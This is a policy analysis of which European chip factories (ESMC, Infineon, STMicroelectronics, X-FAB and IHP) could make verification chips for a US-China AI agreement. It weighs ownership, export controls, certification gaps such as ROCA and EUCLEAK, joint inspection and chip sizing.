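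ESMC's first president, Christian Koitzsch, previously ran the Bosch chip plant next door. But a president may know little about what happens to a particular mask. Much of the detailed knowledge will come from Taiwan, where TSMC has been training students from Saxony, and Taiwanese engineers will probably help start the production line.

Masks could be a bigger weakness. TSMC makes most of its own masks in Taiwan and does not appear to have announced a mask shop for ESMC. Without a special arrangement, the treaty masks might come from Taiwan, where inspectors based in Dresden could not watch them being made. Dresden has an advanced mask maker, AMTC, but GlobalFoundries is one of its owners. The two states could still use either supplier if their engineers checked every arriving mask against the agreed design.

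Taiwanese companies may also supply some of the fab's equipment and materials. 廖 (2026) reported in *台積電ESMC估2027年底生產* that Taiwan's association of chip-equipment makers and Silicon Saxony, the regional industry group, have agreed to bring their members together to serve ESMC and other European customers. Using Taiwanese suppliers could slightly reduce the fab's dependence on American parts, but would also give Chinese security officials more Taiwanese companies to examine.

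### What could Taipei forbid?

Taiwan's export controls mainly cover goods and technology leaving Taiwan, so they would not normally apply to finished chips shipped from Dresden to Shanghai. They could apply if TSMC's head office sent controlled files to Chinese engineers. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers, which would complicate any exchange with Huawei's engineers about fitting the chip into their servers.

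Joint inspection could conflict with Taiwan's National Security Act, which makes it a crime to pass trade secrets about "national core key technologies" to China, with prison terms of up to 12 years. The government's list of these technologies includes chip production at 14 nm and below. A Taiwanese engineer in Dresden who explained a 12 nm process to Chinese inspectors might face prosecution in Taiwan. Production at 28 nm is not on the list, but chip-security technology is, so TSMC would want written clearance from Taipei for the design and the inspection plan.

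Taiwan also restricts how advanced its companies' foreign factories can be. This should not affect ESMC, because its Dresden factory's processes are many generations older than the 2 nm process TSMC brought into volume production in Taiwan in late 2025.

Taipei would therefore have some power over an agreement it had not helped negotiate. Its shareholding is a small part of that power. The government's National Development Fund owns 6.38% of TSMC and has a seat on the board, according to TSMC's 2025 annual report, and no shareholder owns 10% or more. The threat of prosecution would probably influence TSMC's staff more than one director's vote would.

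### Nanjing's "permanent" permission

The Nanjing fab depends on American machines and parts, as the Dresden fab will. It used to receive them under a blanket permission from the US Commerce Department. TSMC called this a "permanent authorization" in its 2024 annual report, published in April 2025. The department withdrew the permission later that year, and it ended in December.

An annual export licence replaced the Nanjing fab's validated end-user (VEU) status. TSMC says the licence has kept the fab running without interruption, but the company cannot promise that the US Commerce Department will renew it. TrendForce's *TSMC Dismisses Nanjing Risks as VEU Expires* (2025) reports that Roger Luo, TSMC's head in China, told customers shortly before the change that supplies were secure. Investors and customers still wondered whether the new system would permanently cap Nanjing's output.

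Washington has less reason to restrict a fab in Germany than one in China. But Chinese negotiators could still point to TSMC's Nanjing fab if an American official offered a permanent exemption for verification chips.

### The chips that reached Huawei

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, then its second-largest customer, in 2020, after the United States extended its export rules to foreign-made chips for Huawei. TSMC-made chips still turned up in Huawei's products in 2024.

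In October 2024 TSMC told American and Taiwanese authorities that a customer's chip might have gone to a restricted company. Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips* (2025) reported that intermediaries had passed the chips to Huawei. According to the Taipei Times (2025), the United States later blacklisted 16 Chinese companies, including Sophgo, a chip designer that allegedly helped Huawei get the chips. TSMC was still answering the authorities' requests when it published its 2025 annual report.

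TSMC says a foundry can see little of what happens to a chip after its customer receives it. A registered verification chip would be easier to track, but the inquiry gives TSMC a strong reason to refuse any delivery whose legality is uncertain. ESMC would probably insist on an explicit American licence to supply chips for data centres with Huawei servers, even if its lawyers thought none was required.

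TSMC has even more American business to lose than GlobalFoundries, although it has no American head office that could receive direct orders about Dresden. Customers with head offices in North America provided 75% of TSMC's $122 billion revenue in 2025, and Chinese customers provided 9%, or about $11 billion. TSMC's Arizona subsidiary also has an agreement with the Commerce Department for up to $6.6 billion in grants.

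China can apply some pressure in the other direction. Its 2021 rules let Chinese companies sue a multinational that harms them by obeying a foreign law, if the commerce ministry has prohibited compliance with that law. A Chinese data-centre operator could conceivably seek damages from TSMC, which wholly owns fabs in Nanjing and Shanghai. The threat might persuade TSMC to apply for a licence more quickly, but it would be unlikely to make the company defy a refusal.

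### Would Beijing accept a Taiwanese parent?

The problem of Taiwan's sovereignty looks manageable. China would not sign an agreement that treated Taiwan as a state, but the text would need to mention only ESMC, which is a German company, or the trustee that ordered the chips. Chinese authorities have long dealt with TSMC as an investor and supplier without accepting Taiwan's independence.

China's fear of tampering would be harder to overcome. Taiwan's intelligence services work against Beijing and cooperate with Washington, and China's Ministry of State Security has publicly accused Taiwanese military hackers of attacking Chinese networks. Chinese officials would have to assume that those services could recruit an engineer at ESMC or someone handling the masks in Taiwan. There is no evidence that TSMC has ever tampered with a customer's chip, and doing so would hurt its whole business,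 but that might not deter a recruit.

Huawei's use of TSMC silicon is weak evidence that Chinese engineers trust the company. They evidently wanted the chips, but TSMC apparently did not know that Huawei was the real buyer, so a hostile employee could not easily have singled out those wafers. At ESMC, everyone handling the treaty wafers would know what they were for. Hiding the buyer offers some protection, which an official verification programme can have only if the trustee buys ordinary chips that ESMC has already made for other customers.

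A crisis over Taiwan would also threaten supply just when the agreement was under the greatest strain. If China blockaded the island, ESMC might lose access to its masks and to help from TSMC's specialists, and TSMC would be unlikely to keep making chips for China. The interruption would hurt the United States as well, because neither country could get verification chips for new data centres. Both would have to rely on their reserves of finished chips until another foundry could take over.

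For these reasons, Beijing would probably reject ESMC as its sole supplier but might accept it as one of two. Pairing ESMC with GlobalFoundries would not help much, because both parent companies depend heavily on Washington. A second fab whose parent is neither American nor Taiwanese would help more.

### Why Washington would be more comfortable

American companies already rely on TSMC for most of their advanced AI processors, so American officials could hardly argue that its factories are unfit to make a small security chip. They would probably accept chips made by ESMC for a third party's computers and, with joint inspection, perhaps for traffic recorders.

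They would worry about two risks that matter less at GlobalFoundries. Chinese intelligence has strong reasons to recruit Taiwanese chip engineers and shares a language with them. And if Beijing took control of Taiwan, it could also gain control of TSMC, which holds 70% of ESMC. The agreement would need to specify who would vote TSMC's shares in that case, since Germany might otherwise have to seize the fab during a war.

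### Could the European owners or Germany change the answer?

A European majority would be of limited help. If TSMC sold 21% of ESMC to its three European partners, they would hold 51% and could instruct the managers, but the fab would still need TSMC's process licences, software and engineers. TSMC also has no obvious reason to sell. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt (2023), found that the partners' present stakes give them only limited access to the fab's capacity.

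The partners could contribute more through their staff, since Infineon and NXP both have long experience with security chips. Their engineers could check treaty masks on arrival, and one of them could be the second person to approve each change to a mask file or test program. An insider from TSMC would then need an accomplice from another company. Washington might object that Infineon and NXP make roughly a third of their sales in China, so the agreement should let each government reject particular people.

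The German state could do the most to protect supply, by paying ESMC to keep spare masks, machine parts and complete process instructions in Dresden, and to train enough local engineers to run the 28 nm line for a year without help from Taiwan. ESMC could test these preparations by making one treaty batch with its links to head office switched off. TSMC might resist leaving so much knowledge in Germany, though it would have less to protect at 28 nm than at 12 nm. A government shareholding would add little to these measures, and it might make Chinese officials who remember the BND's part in Crypto AG trust the chips less.

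## Could Infineon or STMicroelectronics make the chips?

Infineon and STMicroelectronics (ST) have no American or Taiwanese parent company, and both have decades of experience with security chips. Infineon is based near Munich, and ST's largest shareholders are the French and Italian states. ST is the better candidate host because it makes suitable digital chips at its own fab in France, whereas Infineon buys the silicon for several of its recent security chips from factories in Taiwan and Singapore.

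### Fabs that mainly serve their owners

Both companies are integrated device manufacturers, so they plan production around their own products and take outside designs only as an exception. For years ST let universities put small test circuits on its 28 nm wafers through CMP, a service centre in Grenoble, and it makes custom chips for some large customers. A treaty chip would need a similar special arrangement, and whenever the fab was full, the chip would compete for capacity with products that earn ST far more.

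The United States and China could instead buy a finished product. This would suit a simple signing chip, especially one made before the negotiations began. But the manufacturer would own the design, so inspectors who photographed every cell on the chip could not check the pictures against it unless Infineon or ST opened its files to American and Chinese engineers. Either company would hesitate, because those files describe the defences of bank cards and passports that use the same circuits.

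### Where Infineon's security chips come from

Infineon had delivered more than 10 billion security controllers with its Integrity Guard protection by June 2025, according to Silicon Saxony. A security controller is a small computer that stores keys and resists attempts to read them. Infineon's *M7892 G12 Security Target Lite* (2024) recommends one 90 nm model for use "wherever a secure root of trust is required". Infineon also makes Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs) for computers.

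A newer controller, the TEGRION SLC22, already has much of what a signing chip needs. Two processors do the same work in step so that the chip can catch an error in either one. The chip encrypts its memory, generates random numbers in hardware and raises an alarm if its sensors detect tampering. Customers can load their own software without giving Infineon a copy, and can then permanently disable loading. American and Chinese engineers could therefore write the signing program together and install it outside the factory.

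The SLC22 could not record data-centre traffic, because it has only the slow connections typical of cards and small devices. Its certified functions also include none of the Chinese algorithms Beijing would probably want. The two states could add these as software, but the existing certificate would not cover them.

Manufacturers describe each certified chip in a public document called a security target, which often names the factory. The table draws on Infineon's *IFX_CCI_00007Ah/8Fh A11/R11/M11 Security Target Lite* (2025) for the SLC22, *Security Target for SLB9672_2.0 v15* (2025) for a TPM, and *IFX_CCI_000Dh ... Security Target Lite* (2025) for a group of older controllers.

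| Product | Main use | Source of the silicon |
|---|---|---|
| TEGRION SLC22 | Smart cards and other secure devices | TSMC's Fab 15 in Taiwan, and nowhere else |
| OPTIGA TPM SLB9672 | Security module in computers | Tainan, Taiwan |
| 40 nm controllers | Smart cards | GlobalFoundries' Fab 7 in Singapore, and nowhere else |

Buying these products would bring back the ownership problem and lose the advantage of a European factory. Taiwan's government could also block exports of chips made there.

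Infineon might move a TEGRION chip to ESMC, which it partly owns, if ESMC offers the right built-in memory. The chip would need a new certificate because the current one covers only silicon from Fab 15. TSMC would still run the production line, so the move would help more with inspection and supply than with Chinese fears of tampering.

Infineon's older lines in Dresden are a more interesting possibility. They make over 400 products for all four of the company's divisions, according to an Infineon fact sheet. Infineon (2025) told the site's neighbours that chips made there go into identity cards, and Silicon Saxony mentions security and chip-card products in its description of the plant. Dresden therefore probably still makes some security chips, most likely at 90 nm or above. That is too coarse for a traffic recorder but fine enough for a signing chip, and easier to inspect than newer nodes.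 Before relying on these lines, the two governments would need to know which security chips they make and how long Infineon intends to keep making them.

### The new Dresden fab makes power chips

Infineon opened a €5 billion fab beside these lines on July 2, 2026, several months early. The fab received about €1 billion in public funding, according to Evertiq's *Infineon opens €5 billion Smart Power Fab in Dresden* (2026). It doubles the site's capacity, but Infineon (2026) describes the fab's products as power semiconductors and analog/mixed-signal chips. Power semiconductors switch and convert electricity, while mixed-signal chips connect digital circuits to physical quantities such as voltage.

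Some of these chips, such as switches that also measure the current flowing through them, contain a little digital logic. But processes for handling high currents are poorly suited to the dense logic of a traffic recorder or guarantee processor, so the new fab adds almost nothing to Europe's capacity for verification chips. The fab could matter if an agreement involved metering the electricity used by AI servers, since Infineon expects its Dresden chips to help power AI data centres. A separate security chip would still have to sign the readings.

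### What does a security certificate cover?

A buyer who cannot inspect a security chip usually relies on a certificate under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. The manufacturer states what the product protects and against whom. A licensed laboratory then tests those claims, and a government agency reviews the laboratory's work before issuing the certificate. In Germany the agency is the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI).

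Evaluation levels run from EAL1 to EAL7, the most thorough. Infineon's SLC22 has a target of EAL6, the 40 nm controllers EAL5 and the TPM EAL4, each with additional requirements. The targets also specify how strong an attacker the chip should resist. The TPM's target covers attackers with "moderate" potential, which is a low standard for a chip that would sit for years in a building controlled by a rival state. BSI (2025) certified another Infineon controller at the "High" level of the EU's newer scheme, with the most demanding grade of vulnerability testing.

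Certification also covers production. Auditors check how a fab controls entry, keeps track of design files and masks, and protects wafers on their way out. A fab can get its site certified and use that certificate to support the certification of many chips. GlobalFoundries Dresden's certificate (BSI, 2024) covers only chip manufacturing and was valid until May 15, 2026. It is expressly not an endorsement or warranty of the site. GlobalFoundries had spent less than €10 million over two years improving the site's security and computer systems, according to Evertiq, so another host could probably afford to do the same.

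These audits would help protect treaty chips from thieves and careless employees. They are much less useful against a dishonest manufacturer, because the manufacturer supplies much of the evidence. Infineon's document for the SLC22 lists eleven threats, including physical probing, poor random numbers and fake software updates, but it does not list a manufacturer deliberately planting a weakness. The evaluation also leaves out the customer's own software, so a treaty's signing program would need a separate evaluation.

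Neither the United States nor China would have to accept a German certificate. The United States belongs to an international agreement to recognize other members' certificates, but for most products the agreement covers only the lower levels of evaluation. China is not a member and would presumably insist on its own tests.

### Two flaws that the evaluators missed

Researchers have twice found serious flaws in certified Infineon products, both in the cryptographic software that Infineon supplied with its chips.

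| | ROCA | EUCLEAK |
|---|---|---|
| Made public | October 2017 | September 2024 |
| Faulty function | Creating one common type of key | Signing with ECDSA |
| Products affected | Identity cards, TPMs in many laptops, security keys | Security keys, TPMs and other products with the same software |
| Time undetected | At least five years | About 14 years |
| Remedy | Software updates, new keys and some replacement devices | Corrected software, but many older devices could not be updated |

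A team led by Masaryk University in the Czech Republic discovered ROCA. The flaw probably affected tens of millions of devices, though the exact number is unknown. Estonia alone had issued about 750,000 vulnerable identity cards. Its government learned of the flaw at the end of August 2017 and suspended the cards' certificates in early November. Most cardholders could restore their cards with an online update, because the cards supported another type of key.

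Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab found EUCLEAK. An attacker needs laboratory equipment and physical possession of the device, so the risk to ordinary security key owners is small. A verification chip would be more exposed, because the data-centre operator would have it for years and might have access to a national laboratory. ECDSA is also the signature method an American-designed verification chip would most likely use.

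EUCLEAK survived about 80 high-level certifications. If each had given an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the probability that all 80 would miss it would have been

(1 − 0.05)⁸⁰ ≈ 0.017

or less than 2%. The evaluations were evidently not independent in this sense. Laboratories use similar methods and often reuse earlier results, so a long list of certificates may add little to the first one.

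There is no sign that Infineon introduced either flaw deliberately. But a government that relied on the certificates would have been just as exposed to a deliberate flaw, and a foreign intelligence service that found either flaw first could have exploited it secretly. Inspecting the fab would not have helped, because an honest fab would accurately reproduce a faulty design, and microscope images of the chip would match the design files. A state should therefore treat a certificate as a minimum requirement and also have its own laboratories attack the chip, with full access to the software and a right to publish what they find.

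The two states would need a way to repair chips already in use. Infineon's TPM accepts an update only if Infineon has encrypted and signed it. This keeps out criminals, but neither state could read an update before installing it, and Infineon could change the behaviour of every chip. A treaty chip should accept only readable updates that both states have signed. The states would also need enough spare chips to replace any that software could not fix.

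They should also read the certificates closely. Infineon's TPM was originally certified as a full security module, but the August 2025 recertification covers only the process for updating it to a newer version. The reason may be EUCLEAK, which was published less than a year earlier. A buyer who checked only whether the chip was on a list of certified products could easily miss the narrower scope.

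### STMicroelectronics and its two state shareholders

ST is a Dutch company with its head office near Geneva. France and Italy share equal control of a holding company that owns 27.5% of ST's shares. The two governments can propose members of ST's supervisory board and could easily discourage a hostile buyer. A Dutch foundation can also acquire special shares to resist a takeover, so ST is less likely than GlobalFoundries to change hands during an agreement.

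ST's supervisory board does not always do what the governments want. In 2025 it rejected a treasury official whom the Italian government had proposed, and Italy's economy minister publicly criticised the company's management. The dispute suggests that neither government can easily give ST orders openly, but this independence offers less protection against secret orders.

ST's main digital fab, in Crolles near Grenoble, runs a 28 nm FD-SOI process that ST helped pioneer and a newer 18 nm version that ST developed with South Korea's Samsung. The 18 nm process includes phase-change memory, which keeps its contents without power. Either process could produce a signing chip or a modest guarantee processor. A traffic recorder would probably need a separate receiver chip for the newest links, as at GlobalFoundries Dresden. The 28 nm process would be the safer starting point for inspection, though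 changes beneath the insulating layer would be a concern here too.

ST appears to have enough capacity. In 2025 it planned to raise capacity at Crolles to 14,000 wafers a week by 2027, enough to make ten million verification chips in less than five days. It also planned to convert an older fab on the site to wafer testing and advanced packaging. If that plant could handle verification chips, joint inspectors could follow them through most of production without leaving Crolles. Soitec, in neighbouring Bernin, makes the special wafers that FD-SOI requires.

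Crolles might not stay free of American involvement. ST and GlobalFoundries announced a shared fab there in 2022, with up to €2.9 billion in French aid, but the project later stalled. If it resumed, China would want treaty wafers kept away from the lines and computer systems that GlobalFoundries used.

ST has also sold a certified chip with a security flaw. In 2019 researchers recovered signing keys from one of its certified TPMs, and ST had to issue a software update.

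### ST's production in China

ST announced in November 2024 that the Chinese foundry Hua Hong would start making ST's 40 nm microcontrollers in Wuxi by the end of 2025. Microcontrollers are small computers used in cars, appliances and industrial machines. ST also owns 49% of its joint venture with the Chinese company Sanan in Chongqing, and it has long packaged chips at another joint venture in Shenzhen.

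ST's arrangement with Hua Hong could offer the same benefits as a possible one between GlobalFoundries and a Chinese foundry, without an American company on the European side. If ST made the same 40 nm design in Crolles and Wuxi, engineers could compare images of the two chips, and the United States and China could install them in pairs. Matching images would not prove the chips safe, since both fabs would reproduce any flaw in ST's design.

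American officials would still have to accept a Chinese-made chip in American data centres. They might do so if the chip received only hashes and American equipment checked everything it sent.

Washington would also see a risk in this partnership, because engineers at Hua Hong need detailed knowledge of ST's 40 nm process, and Chinese intelligence could use that knowledge to design a hard-to-spot trojan. The treaty's parties could avoid most of this risk by using 28 nm FD-SOI, which the Hua Hong agreement does not appear to cover, but they would then lose the benefit of comparing the two factories.

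### Does European ownership solve the problem?

Making the chips at STMicroelectronics' factory in Crolles, France, would solve part of the trust problem, because nobody at an American or Taiwanese head office could appoint ST's managers, demand its mask files or send engineers to its production lines. China would probably find Crolles easier to accept than GlobalFoundries Dresden or ESMC. France's public criticism of Pax Silica might also help a little, although the EU as a whole has joined it.

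American export law would apply in much the same way, because Crolles also uses American machines. ST also has valuable American customers, including Apple, and would be reluctant to risk their business for a small treaty contract.

European ownership also does not remove the suspicion that Crypto AG created, since ST has its head office in Switzerland, as Crypto did, and Infineon began as part of Siemens, which once advised Crypto. Chinese officials would probably ask for the same joint inspection at Crolles as in Dresden, though they might be easier to satisfy.

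The United States seems to judge European chipmakers case by case. Infineon abandoned its purchase of Wolfspeed, a maker of power and radio chips, in 2017 because of American security objections. In 2020, American officials and China's competition authority both let Infineon expand substantially by buying the Californian chipmaker Cypress. But approving a merger requires much less trust than relying on a chip to expose cheating.

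American officials would worry most about ST's Chinese partners and its sales in China. They could reasonably ask that nobody involved with Hua Hong handle treaty designs and that none of the chips pass through Shenzhen. With those safeguards, Washington would probably accept Crolles as one of two suppliers and might accept it as the only supplier for a third party's computers.

Crolles could therefore be the partner that the two Dresden foundries lack. If a chip from Crolles were paired with one from GlobalFoundries or ESMC, the two would be made in different countries by companies with different owners, using different design libraries. Production would still depend on American machines, so the pairing would protect better against tampering than against an American decision to stop deliveries.

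ST might decline the work. An order worth roughly $27 million a year would be about 0.2% of its sales, and it would bring foreign inspectors into a fab full of ST's own products. The French and Italian states own shares in ST, so they could press it to take part, and they could pay it for the disruption. Infineon would be easier to recruit for a smaller job, such as supplying a signing chip from its older Dresden lines or lending security engineers to check another company's design.

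## What could X-FAB and IHP make on older processes?

A signing chip is also the most that X-FAB or IHP could realistically make, because neither offers a digital process finer than 110 nm. X-FAB is a commercial foundry headquartered in Belgium, with factories in Europe, Malaysia and Texas. IHP is a German research institute that makes chips in small numbers. IHP publishes much of the information that foundries usually keep confidential, so American and Chinese engineers could check its chips more easily than most.

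### How much larger would the chip be?

A chip's area grows roughly with the square of its node number. Moving a design from 28 nm to 130 nm therefore multiplies its area by about

(130/28)² ≈ 22

A 50 mm² guarantee processor would grow to almost 1,100 mm². Lithography machines can expose at most about 858 mm² at once, so a fab could not make it as an ordinary single chip. At 110 nm it would cover about 770 mm² and just fit, but very few would work, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. Even if 85% did work, making ten million working chips would take about 476,000 wafers of 200 mm, roughly a year's output from X-FAB's Malaysian plant.

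A chip that only holds a key and signs reports is much smaller. If it took up 2 mm² at 28 nm, it would need about 43 mm² at 130 nm. The number of whole chips on a 200 mm wafer would be about

π × 200²/(4 × 43) − π × 200/√(2 × 43) ≈ 731 − 68 = 663

With an 85% yield, that gives about 560 good chips per wafer, so ten million chips would take about 18,000 wafers. At 110 nm, the chip would shrink to 31 mm² and the same order would take about 12,600 wafers.

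These figures are rough because node names no longer measure a particular part of the transistor. Some parts of a chip, such as connection pads and tamper sensors, also shrink little at finer nodes, so a real signing chip would probably grow by less than 22 times. A prototype security chip that IHP made at 130 nm, described below, covered only 13.7 mm². Ten million chips of that size would need about 5,400 wafers, though a finished product would need several functions that the prototype lacked.

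The main technical advantage of an older process is that inspectors can image its larger features more reliably, as the microscope tests at 90 nm and 28 nm suggest. It has no advantage in quantity, because a 28 nm fab could make ten million of the 2 mm² chips on only about 340 wafers of 300 mm. The other reasons to consider X-FAB and IHP are their ownership and openness.

### X-FAB's six factories

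X-FAB makes chips for more than 400 customers and designs none of its own. It specialises in chips that handle signals from the physical world, such as pressure, light and temperature, mostly for cars, industry and medical devices. Its processes range from 1 µm (1,000 nm) to 110 nm.

| Site | Main work | Possible role |
|---|---|---|
| Corbeil-Essonnes, France | Digital and mixed-signal chips | Main European producer |
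| Dresden, Germany | Digital and mixed-signal chips, apparently at coarser nodes | Limited |
| Erfurt, Germany | Changing over to microsystems, such as tiny pressure sensors | None |
| Itzehoe, Germany | Microsystems | None |
| Kuching, Malaysia | Digital and mixed-signal chips | Reserve supplier outside Europe |
| Lubbock, Texas | Power chips made of silicon carbide | None |

X-FAB's newest European investment would not help. The company has begun building a clean room in Erfurt with €127.4 million from the German federal government and the state of Thuringia, but it is for microsystems and photonics (Evertiq's *X-FAB breaks ground on Chips Act-funded cleanroom in Erfurt* (2026)). Production should start at the end of 2028 (ntv's *Bau einer millionenschweren Chipfabrik in Erfurt beginnt* (2026)).

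X-FAB's plant in Kuching, in the Malaysian state of Sarawak, is the largest of the sites that could make a signing chip. A $600 million expansion, opened in September 2025, raised its capacity from 30,000 to 40,000 wafers a month. The 18,000 wafers needed for ten million signing chips would take about two weeks of the plant's full capacity. X-FAB does not appear to publish a comparable figure for Corbeil-Essonnes. If we assume the French plant could process only 10,000 wafers a month, the order would use 15% of its annual capacity.

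X-FAB probably has spare capacity now. Compound Semiconductor's *X-FAB announces Q2 results* (2026) reported that X-FAB's chief executive, Damien Macq, mentioned available capacity when commenting on its results for the second quarter of 2026. That capacity may not last. According to X-FAB's *Half Year Report 2026* (2026), more customers are trying to secure production as foundries in Asia fill up.

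The two governments could use a type of contract that X-FAB already offers. Some customers commit to buying agreed quantities at agreed prices over three years, and X-FAB pays penalties if it fails to deliver on time. According to its annual report, X-FAB held $237 million at the end of 2025 in deposits from customers who had reserved capacity. A European trustee could sign such a contract for both countries, but a penalty would not replace the chips if an export ban stopped deliveries.

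X-FAB would also have more reason than STMicroelectronics to want the work. At an assumed price of $1,000 per wafer, an order of 18,000 wafers would bring in $18 million, or about 2% of X-FAB's yearly sales. X-FAB keeps its processes running for more than 15 years, so it could probably still supply replacement chips late in an agreement.

The new 110 nm process looks more suitable than the older ones. X-FAB has developed its first megabit flash memory for this process, and it was ready for prototypes by the end of 2025. The memory could hold a signing program and its keys when the power is off. X-FAB designs such ready-made circuit blocks itself, while many foundries buy them from other companies, so inspectors would have fewer firms to ask for design files. But X-FAB is little known for security chips, and the two states would have to test the memory's resistance to tampering from scratch.

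### A Belgian company with Malaysian officials on its board

Two Belgian holding companies own almost half of X-FAB. Elex, owned by the entrepreneur Roland Duchâtelet, has 25.0%, and Sensinnovat, represented by the former chief executive Rudi De Winter, has 24.9%. The state of Sarawak holds 11.4% through Sarawak Technology Holdings. Stock market investors own the remaining 38.7%.

Sarawak has more influence over X-FAB than its shareholding alone would give it. The chairman of X-FAB's board, Hamid bin Bugo, is a former state secretary of Sarawak, and another of the eight directors is the state's current financial secretary. More than half of the company's long-term assets are in Malaysia, compared with 19% in France and 17% in Germany. Sarawak might therefore press X-FAB to make the chips in Kuching. They would then not be made in Europe, and Malaysian law would govern their export. The trustee's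 contract should specify which factory makes the chips.

The US government has much weaker financial ties to X-FAB than to GlobalFoundries. In December 2024 the Commerce Department signed non-binding preliminary terms for up to $50 million towards X-FAB's Lubbock plant, which NIST's *X-Fab (Texas)* describes as the only high-volume silicon carbide foundry in the United States. NIST still lists the money as proposed. Lubbock accounts for about 8% of X-FAB's long-term assets.

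Chinese officials would probably find this ownership easier to accept than that of any other foundry considered so far. X-FAB has no American or Taiwanese parent, and its only large government shareholder is the Malaysian state of Sarawak, which is on good terms with China. ST's two government shareholders, France and Italy, are NATO members. But Sarawak's directors could do little to protect Beijing against tampering, because they would not see what happened to a mask in France. French intelligence could still try to recruit someone in the factory, and X-FAB would have to obey American export rules to keep its machines running.

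A cut-off of American parts might take longer to stop an older line, because 200 mm machines have a large second-hand market and more companies can repair them. That could give China some extra time, though probably not full independence from American suppliers.

American officials would look harder at Malaysia. They have worried about buyers using the country to route restricted AI processors to China, and some would be uneasy about a Sarawak official chairing the company that made the chips. X-FAB is also seeking more business in China, where it has begun working with sensor customers and matching its development plans to local manufacturers' needs, though the country still accounts for only about an eighth of its sales. Washington could address most of these concerns by limiting production to X-FAB's French plant in Corbeil-Essonnes and keeping the treaty files off the company's shared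 computers. A signing chip has few functions, so the United States would probably accept one made there with joint inspection.

Kuching could still be useful as a reserve. If X-FAB ran the same process and cell library at both plants, inspectors could compare images of chips from France and Malaysia, as they might with ST's chips from Crolles and Wuxi. They would again miss anything someone had put into the files both plants used.

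### IHP's small production line

IHP, the Leibniz Institute for High Performance Microelectronics, is in Frankfurt (Oder), on Germany's border with Poland. The federal government and the state of Brandenburg provide its core funding. The institute is best known for very fast transistors containing germanium, which it develops for radio and optical communications. It also offers a version of its 130 nm process without these transistors, and that version would be the natural choice for a signing chip.

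IHP's line runs day and night in a 1,000 m² clean room and uses 200 mm wafers. Its commercial service makes from a few dozen to several thousand chips per customer, according to Abachy's *SiGe:C BiCMOS Technology*, a trade catalogue. Cut chips ship about ten weeks after the design files arrive. IHP does not appear to publish how many wafers it makes each year, but its scale is clearly too small for ten million chips. At 560 good chips per wafer, 5,000 signing chips would need nine wafers, while ten million would need 18,000.

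Universities, research institutes, their spin-offs and other companies can order through Europractice, a European service that combines many customers' designs on shared wafers. The smallest block it sells on IHP's processes is 0.8 mm² (Europractice, 2026). Customers willing to publish their designs can use cheaper runs, which take about six months for the plain process and eight for the one with fast transistors. The basic order contains 20 unpackaged chips (Grabinski, 2025, *Low Cost Open Source MPW Access with IHP 130nm BiCMOS OpenPDK*).

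IHP has also offered space free of charge on publicly funded runs, but only for non-commercial work such as teaching and research. A test chip for a future treaty might qualify, but it would have to be small. IHP (2025) prefers designs below 2 mm² for its open runs and takes larger ones only if there is room. A full signing chip would therefore need a paid run of its own.

IHP does not appear to have published specific rules on Chinese partners, but it considers possible export restrictions when choosing open designs. Under its 2023 China strategy, the German government will either refuse to fund joint research that is likely to drain German know-how or attach conditions to the funding. A Chinese institute would therefore find it harder to become a research partner than to examine chips ordered by a European trustee. Chinese visits to the line could also be a problem, because IHP's fast transistors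 are useful in radar and satellite links. A signing chip made on the plain process would involve much less sensitive technology, and published design files generally need no export licence.

### What does an open design kit let both states check?

IHP is one of the few fabs that publish a process design kit. As of March 2023, the kit covered SG13G2, the version of IHP's 130 nm process with fast transistors. Anyone can download the rules for drawing circuits, a library of standard cells and models of transistor behavior. The published specifications also describe the main processing steps, show a cross-section of the chip and list the electrical values used to pass or fail a wafer (IHP).

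This would make several parts of joint inspection easier:

- American and Chinese engineers could search the cell library for lookalike cells without first signing an agreement with IHP.
- Each country could generate the chip's layout from the published circuit description on its own computers, then compare the result with the file sent to the fab.
- Inspectors could compare microscope images with the layout of every cell without asking IHP to release confidential files. Independent researchers could do so too, which would make it harder for either government to invent or conceal a fault.
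- Both countries could measure test transistors on finished wafers and compare the results with the published limits. Grabinski notes that customers can rent a wafer for measurements.

The kit does not prove how IHP made a particular wafer. A dishonest employee could use a different mask or change the electrical properties of a few transistors while leaving the test transistors alone. The wafer would pass the published tests, so the two states would still need the joint inspection described earlier.

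The kit is also an experimental preview not yet meant for production, according to IHP's *130nm BiCMOS Open Source PDK documentation*. IHP derived it from a confidential kit that customers have used successfully for many designs, so the underlying process is well tested, but the open files may contain mistakes or omissions that the confidential kit does not.

### The HEP security chip

A German project has already used IHP's line to make a security chip with mostly open tools. IHP led the project, called HEP or VE-HEP, which began in March 2021 with funding from the federal research ministry, according to HGI's *development of freely available tools for verification of open source processor designs*. The partners included universities and companies such as the car-software maker Elektrobit and the memory-card maker Swissbit. They wanted to show that engineers could design a realistic security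 chip without depending on closed designs or expensive commercial software.

*Evaluating an open-source hardware approach from HDL to GDS*, by Henkes, Reith and colleagues, describes the resulting chip, a hardware security module that stores keys and performs cryptographic calculations. It was built around VexRiscv, an open processor that uses the free RISC-V instruction set, and had a circuit for AES encryption and extra instructions for multiplying very large numbers. Those instructions could be useful in a treaty chip, because the American and Chinese signature methods, ECDSA and SM2, both rely on such arithmetic. The AES circuit would be better left out, since encryption could bring the chip under export controls.

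The first version covered 11.5 mm², of which 256 kilobytes of working memory took up 10.2 mm². The second version added a better-protected encryption circuit and grew to 13.7 mm². The target speed was only 25 MHz, partly because a software fault prevented the team from optimising the layout. This speed would be far too slow for a traffic recorder but probably fast enough to sign an occasional report. The team produced working chips in about a year and a half.

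Open source files allowed unusually thorough checks. The researchers used formal verification, which tests mathematically whether a circuit meets its specification, and found several rare faults in the processor. They also wrote a tool that rearranges encryption circuits so that their power consumption reveals less about the key. They tested the rearranged circuits on a programmable chip before production and planned to repeat the tests on the manufactured chip.

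Some parts remained closed, however, and two essential ones were missing.

| Part | What the HEP team used | Consequence for a signing chip |
|---|---|---|
| Process design kit | IHP's confidential kit for the first two versions | Outsiders could not check every cell from public files |
| Test circuits | Commercial software inserted them | Both states would have to check what the software added |
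| Final layout checks | Commercial software | Neither state could fully examine the checking tools |
| Metal filling | IHP added it with closed tools | The masks differ from the layout the designers approved |
| Random-number generator | None, for lack of a suitable open design | The chip could not safely create its own key |
| Permanent memory | None, for the same reason | The key would disappear when the power went off |

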